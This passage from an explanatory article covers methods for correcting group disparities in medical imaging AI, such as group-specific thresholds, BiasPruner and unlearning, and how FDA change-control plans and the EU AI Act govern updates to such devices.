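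### Separate thresholds for each group

Setting a lower threshold for an underdiagnosed group does not require retraining the model. In the invented example, if the model ranks patients equally well in both groups, a lower threshold can give group B the same error rates as group A. The model then finds 18 of group B's 20 sick patients instead of 14, and flags 18 of its 180 healthy patients instead of 9.

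The case for lowering a group's threshold is strongest when all of its scores are too low. In the earlier example of a wrong disease rate, z was about 1.2 too low for one group. Lowering that group's threshold from 0.50 to 0.23 flags the same patients as correcting the scores would. Correcting the scores is usually better, because clinicians who see the uncorrected scores would underestimate the patients' risk.

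Separate thresholds are harder to defend if the scores are calibrated in both groups. Suppose a hospital flags patients in group A above a risk of 10% and patients in group B above 6%. Two patients with the same 8% risk then receive different care. A hospital might accept this to equalise detection rates, but it usually can't have both equal error rates and equal calibration when disease rates differ. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, "no finding" models with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration (a correlation of −0.85).

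Separate thresholds for each group are also hard to use in practice. The software must know each patient's group when it reads the scan, but many records lack this information or don't fit a single category. Combining two sexes, four age bands and five racial categories would require 40 thresholds. Thresholds for small groups are unreliable. If a threshold finds 18 of 20 sick patients in a validation set, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The hospital would also have to set all the thresholds again after each update that changed the scores.

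The law may also limit the use of race. A US rule issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires healthcare providers that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule doesn't ban such inputs, but a hospital with a race-specific threshold will probably have to justify it. EU data protection law allows hospitals to process data on ethnic origin only under specified conditions. Medicine has also been moving away from racial adjustments. In 2021, for example, the two main US kidney organisations recommended a formula for kidney function that leaves out race.

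Thresholds based on how the hospital took the image avoid many of these problems. For example, Lotter's separate thresholds for each X-ray view require no information about race. But no threshold can fully make up for a model that ranks one group's patients less accurately.

### Pruning a deliberately biased network

BiasPruner, the method that Bayasi and colleagues propose, does not use group labels to train the network. It assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than signs of disease, so it first encourages the network to learn them. For each image, it minimises

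(1 − p^q)/q,

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct diagnosis and q is 0.7. Compared with the usual loss, −ln p, this reduces an image's influence by a factor of p^q. An image with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence, while a difficult one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%.

The method then divides the training images into easy ones, which the biased network classifies correctly with a probability of at least 0.7, and hard ones, which it confidently gets wrong. Each unit in the network (a filter and its response map) gets a bias score equal to the average variation in the unit's response across the easy images minus the same average for the hard ones. A high score suggests the unit responds mainly to whatever made the easy images easy.

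BiasPruner removes the 60% of units with the highest scores and fine-tunes the rest for 20 passes through the data, with hard images counting up to about four times as much as easy ones. It then freezes the remaining units as a subnetwork for that task and makes the removed ones available for the next task. A later task can reuse only the frozen units that its own pruning keeps, which should limit how much bias carries over from earlier tasks.

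On Fitzpatrick17K, Bayasi and colleagues divided 114 skin conditions into six tasks of 19. An earlier version of the paper also gives results for a separate model for each task, which can't inherit anything from the other tasks:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in true-positive rate between skin types | Accuracy on the darkest skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 0.414 | 0.425 | 0.319 |
| Separate model for each task | 0.472 | 0.251 | 0.430 |
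| PackNet with balanced training data | 0.501 | 0.248 | 0.584 |
| BiasPruner | 0.512 | 0.202 | 0.584 |
| FairDisCo | 0.548 | 0.192 | 0.615 |

BiasPruner did much better than plain PackNet, but balancing PackNet's training data by skin type and diagnosis reduced the gap about four fifths as much. FairDisCo, a debiasing method designed for ordinary training, did best. It used skin-type labels and learned each task separately, so it had no earlier tasks to forget.

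The bias scores contributed little to the result. When the researchers removed units at random rather than by score, accuracy was still 0.508. Accuracy fell to 0.481 when they kept the scores but weighted all images equally during fine-tuning, so the extra weight on hard images seems to matter more. The claim that the method works without group labels also needs qualifying, because the researchers chose the final version of each subnetwork partly by its gap between groups on a validation set.

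An accuracy of 51% is far better than guessing, which would be right less than 1% of the time with 114 conditions. But a tool that named a single diagnosis would be wrong about half the time, so it could not diagnose patients on its own. It might be useful for suggesting a shortlist to a dermatologist, but the study did not test this. Average accuracy also counts missing a melanoma the same as confusing two harmless rashes. The remaining gap of 20 percentage points would be a serious disparity in a clinic.

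The results for the other two datasets were similar. On HAM10000, BiasPruner's age gap was 0.127, compared with 0.302 for PackNet and 0.131 for separate models. On ChestX-ray14, its sex gap was 0.188, almost the same as the 0.192 for PackNet with reweighted data, but BiasPruner was more accurate (0.507 against 0.459).

### Unlearning

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses what it learned from particular examples, without retraining it from scratch. In principle, developers could use it to remove the influence of a skewed group of images. *ErrorEraser* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to incremental models, but it removes the effects of wrong labels, not demographic skew.

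*ErrorEraser* estimates how common each image's features are within the current task's data. It treats images with unusual features as probably mislabelled, selects a few representative ones, and fine-tunes the network to move its decisions about them away from those about normal images. The method does not reuse data from earlier tasks. However, it erases errors while the images that caused them are still available, so it offers no obvious way to repair a model whose initial training set is no longer available.

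The method could also harm small patient groups. Images from a rare group may have unusual features even when their labels are correct, and the method could erase valid knowledge about that group. Cao and colleagues demonstrate the problem of wrong labels with everyday photographs. Anyone applying the method to medical images would first have to check which patients' images it selects.

### When the model moves to another hospital

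A correction that works at one hospital can fail at another. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* compared ordinary training with five other methods, using 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR. At the original hospital, the rate at which ordinarily trained models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Methods such as GroupDRO could close this gap.

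The researchers then tested the models on images from five other collections. In 5 of 16 combinations of finding and patient attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston had only a weak positive correlation with fairness elsewhere. Overall AUC carried over much more consistently, so a developer could see good general performance at a new hospital and wrongly assume that the correction still worked.

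A new gap can appear when a model is used on different data. A model trained on CheXpert to recognise X-rays with no finding had almost the same false-positive rate for men and women. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which created a gap of 3.2 points. Closing the original gap more precisely would not have prevented this.

When no data from the new hospital are available, the study suggests choosing the model version whose features contain the least information about patients' groups. Across 42 combinations of dataset, finding and attribute, this led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the version with the smallest gap in Boston. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ is too small to come from 42 results. It probably reflects repeated resampling of them, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Developers who have local images should use them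 to measure the gap directly.

### Which remedy suits which cause

Zong and colleagues suggest that debiasing methods often fail because each targets one source of bias, while real datasets contain several. Developers therefore need to investigate the cause of a gap before choosing a remedy:

| Cause of the disparity | Most suitable remedy | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Too few patients from a group | More images of that group, then balanced retraining or balanced replay | Repeating old images adds no new patients |
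| Wrong disease rate for a group | Correct the group's scores or, failing that, its threshold | Developers must know the true rate |
| Shortcut that the new images don't contradict | Add images in which the shortcut varies independently of disease, and retrain all layers | Someone has to identify the shortcut |
| Shortcut protected by a method that prevents forgetting | Weaken the protection, or balance the stored images | The model may forget useful knowledge |
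| Poor images of one group | Better images | No weighting or threshold can restore lost detail |
| Missed diagnoses in the labels | New diagnoses from independent tests | Costly, and must include patients the model did not flag |

When bias has several causes, it makes sense to correct the labels first, at least in the test set, because developers can't tell whether any other correction has worked until those labels are right.

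## What regulators require when an imaging model is updated

Correcting an inherited disparity changes a medical device, so the manufacturer may need a regulator's permission before hospitals can use the new version. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises imaging software before it goes on sale. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, report that by June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices based on machine learning. These devices are generally locked, meaning they don't keep learning from the patients they examine. MedTech Dive reported that in November 2024 an FDA official told an advisory committee that the agency had not yet authorised any device that kept learning in this way.

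A locked model changes only when the manufacturer releases a new version. If the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer normally has to submit a new application. Alternatively, the manufacturer can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without applying again. The manufacturer only has to record minor changes in its quality system.

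### The contents of a change control plan

A 2022 law gave the FDA explicit power to authorise predetermined change control plans. The agency described what it expects from them in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued a new edition in August 2025. The guidance consists of recommendations, and FDA officials stressed in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that plans are optional. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer must follow it exactly. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) warn in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that departing from it can put the device in breach of US law.

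One of a plan's three parts, the description of modifications, lists specific changes that keep the device within its intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer of a skin-lesion tool extends it to more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. Adding thermal images or selling the tool directly to patients would fall outside the plan. A plan can also cover retraining on a larger dataset from a group of patients for whom the manufacturer previously had too little data, so it could be used to correct under-representation.

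The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It also sets, in advance, the criteria an update must meet. If an update fails to meet them and the manufacturer can't resolve the cause, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, relative to the unchanged device. It also covers the combined effect of all the changes.

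### Bias and subgroups in the FDA guidance

According to Brown and Szewczyk's summary, the August 2025 edition calls for representative data, test images from several sites, and strategies to reduce bias. It also covers monitoring for changes in subgroup performance and criteria for returning to an earlier version of the model.

The December 2024 edition is more detailed and recommends data that represent the intended patients by race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age, including combinations of these. It states that bias may be "inherent from historical datasets" and recommends that manufacturers explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data. They should also explain how the data behind the first version relate to the data behind every later one. This last recommendation comes closest to addressing inherited bias, and a manufacturer that follows it will have many of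 the records needed to investigate a disparity later.

The FDA also recommends testing an updated model against both the original version and the most recent one. Suppose the tests allow sensitivity to fall by up to 5 percentage points, and two updates lower it in one group from 78% to 75% and then to 72%. Each update passes a comparison with the version before it, but the second fails a comparison with the original.

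An appendix lists questions for manufacturers to consider, including how they will deal with biases caused by unequal access to treatment in the past, whether retraining could introduce bias, and whether errors in the reference diagnoses are independent of the model's errors or tend to occur in the same patients. The last question matters when clinicians have seen the model's output before making the diagnosis.

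The manufacturer and the FDA's reviewers decide how to answer the appendix's questions. The appendix sets no maximum gap between groups and no minimum number of patients per group, and the FDA notes that some questions won't apply to every device.

### Few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found 794, of which 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers also checked how many plans reported each of four elements:

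| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How the manufacturer will notify users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

More than a quarter of the plans did not report an impact assessment, the part that should discuss unintended bias. These figures also don't show how many plans include subgroup tests. Among the plans that explained how users would learn of a change, 70% relied on labels or instructions and 33% on a message in the software. A hospital that misses a version change could mix results from two models in the same audit.

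Dabek and colleagues describe the low uptake as a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, and say the barriers remain unidentified. Manufacturers without a plan can still apply to the FDA for each change, but as noted earlier, retraining by any route has been reported for very few devices, and a model that never changes keeps the bias it started with.

### An update to a lung-diagnosis device

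Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which is lung scarring with no known cause. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, along with a plan for changing it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version. The study team includes researchers from the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

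The update adds a second network, which uses the scan and the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). The software combines the two networks' results, or uses the original network alone if any of that patient information is missing. IMVARIA trained the new network on the same group of patients as the first, so a skew in that group could affect the updated version through both networks.

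The researchers ran both versions on scans from the 300 patients in the study that had supported the first authorisation, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, or three more patients correctly identified, and specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the plan required only non-inferiority, meaning evidence that the new version was not worse by more than 10 percentage points. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so the update passed.

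The plan's protocol also required IMVARIA to confirm non-inferiority in subgroups before release. The article reports formal tests only for the whole cohort and calls its subgroup comparisons exploratory, so it doesn't establish that the update met this requirement. The cohort was probably too small for a convincing test in every group. With 83 cases, the interval for sensitivity was about 10 points wide. In a group with a quarter as many cases, it would be about 20 points wide, and a test could easily fail to rule out a 10-point fall even if the update was as good as the old version.

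Among patients whose lung function was still good, both versions had a troublingly low sensitivity of 11.8%, so each missed nearly nine in ten cases. The plan also required the updated device to reach a sensitivity above 30%, but only across all patients, and the device would have failed that standard in this group. The study can't show whether the update inherited this weakness, since early disease is hard to see on any scan, but testing against the previous version gave the manufacturer no incentive to fix it.

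### When the previous version is the standard

A non-inferiority test protects patients from a worse model, but it assumes the old model's performance was acceptable. In an invented example, the first version has a sensitivity of 90% in group A and 78% in group B, and there are three possible updates. The margin is 5 percentage points, and the test set is large enough to ignore chance.

| Version | Sensitivity in A | Sensitivity in B | Gap | Non-inferior to the first version? |
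|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 90% | 78% | 12 points | |
| Update X | 91% | 78% | 13 points | Yes, in both groups |
| Update Y | 91% | 74% | 17 points | Yes, in both groups |
| Update Z | 84% | 88% | 4 points, favouring B | No, worse in group A |

Update X passes in both groups although the model still misses 22 of every 100 sick patients in group B. Update Y passes even though it makes group B worse off. Testing each subgroup therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the test compares each group only with its own earlier results. Adding a comparison with the original version doesn't help when the original is the source of the bias.

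Update Z fails the rule, although it finds more sick patients overall if the groups have equal numbers of them. There is a reasonable case for rejecting it, since it would miss six more of every hundred sick patients in group A. But weakening a forgetting penalty or rebalancing the training data may produce this kind of update, and the rule would keep the first version in use.

Requiring a minimum sensitivity in every group would catch failures that a non-inferiority test misses. With a minimum of 85%, the first version and updates X and Y would all fail in group B. The minimum is hard to choose because some groups' disease may be harder for any model or radiologist to see, and a strict minimum could keep a useful device from everyone. Limiting the gap in sensitivity between groups avoids the need for an absolute standard, but a manufacturer could meet the limit by lowering sensitivity in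 the better-off group.

Afdideh and colleagues argue that US and EU rules leave manufacturers to decide which measures and thresholds should stop an update. They built software, AEGIS, to apply such thresholds automatically, and tested it on a sepsis model that used health records. AEGIS sent a retrained version for clinical review because its sensitivity was 70.2%, below the first model's 72.3%. Differences in sensitivity of up to 12 points between age groups or sexes did not breach its fairness limits. The thresholds were illustrative, but they show that a check can flag a 2-point overall decline while allowing a much larger gap between groups.

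### The EU's AI Act

In the EU, imaging software must comply with the 2017 Medical Device Regulation, and the 2024 AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, explain that a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. This includes most diagnostic imaging software. Both laws are binding, unlike the FDA's guidance.

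Article 10 of the AI Act, on data governance, requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. Manufacturers must look for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. Khan and Saeed point out that a hospital dataset can satisfy privacy law and still fail Article 10 because it isn't representative. The Act also allows manufacturers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, which could help where missing records prevent an audit.

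Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after going on sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. It is less clear whether this covers a locked model that the manufacturer retrains every year on hospital records, although the same loop can develop there. Article 10 would still apply to the new training data, and its rules on bias specifically mention outputs that influence future inputs.

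Under the EU AI Act, a system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is either a change to its intended purpose or a change that the manufacturer did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) excludes changes to a continually learning system if the manufacturer defined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. This resembles the American plan, but Afdideh and colleagues note that the EU has no equivalent procedure and that the meaning of "substantial modification" remains ambiguous. An update that the AI Act exempts may still need approval under the Medical Device Regulation, which has its own rules on changes.

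Article 72 requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and check that it still complies. This monitoring is better suited to finding disparities than reports of individual incidents are. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and colleagues of 943 adverse events involving AI devices, which found the FDA's reporting system inadequate, partly because a gradual decline in performance is not a reportable event. A subgroup gap is hard to report for a similar reason, since each missed diagnosis looks like an isolated mistake until somebody counts them by group.

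### Later dates under the Digital Omnibus

None of these high-risk requirements applies to imaging devices yet. They were due to take effect for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. *The National Law Review* reported the new date in July 2026, along with an earlier one, 2 December 2027, for other high-risk systems. Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a manufacturer could avoid Article 10 for some time by not making significant design changes to an old model.

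Medical devices remain within the Act, but the amendment could narrow its requirements for them. Khan and Saeed explain that the European Commission can now limit specific requirements, under defined conditions, where product-specific law gives equivalent protection. Limiting Article 10 would be difficult to justify, because the Medical Device Regulation has no comparable article on training data.

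### Whether to require manufacturers to trace a disparity

Neither the FDA guidance nor the AI Act recommends or requires that a manufacturer establish whether a disparity came from the initial training set. Both address bias in the data and in the resulting device, but a manufacturer can satisfy them without training a second model from a different starting dataset and repeating the updates. Neither sets a maximum disparity between groups.

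The main argument for requiring this test is that the remedy for a gap depends on its cause. If the gap comes from the first dataset, collecting more balanced data for the next update may achieve little, especially if the update method limits changes to the old weights. The manufacturer is also usually the only party able to run the test, since hospitals don't have the training images or earlier versions of the model. The test is easiest to prepare for when the FDA first authorises a device, while the original data still exist.

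An obvious objection to the test is its cost, since the example given earlier needed 96 training jobs. Some manufacturers could not run it at all, because they built their device on another company's foundation model. Khan and Saeed warn that such a manufacturer may be unable to get even the documentation it needs from that company, let alone the training data. Privacy rules may also have required the original images to be deleted.

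A more basic objection is that the gap harms patients wherever it came from. A regulator could set a minimum sensitivity for each group and leave the manufacturer to work out how to reach it. The result of tracing also depends on the alternative dataset, so a manufacturer could choose one that makes the inherited part of the gap look small. An expensive requirement might also discourage updates, which are already rare, and leave the most biased version in use.

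These objections rule out requiring a full experiment for every update. They are weaker against a requirement to keep the initial training set, where the law allows, and every saved version of the model for as long as hospitals use any version derived from them. Regulators could then ask for the experiment when a large gap has persisted through several updates and the test set has enough patients to measure it.
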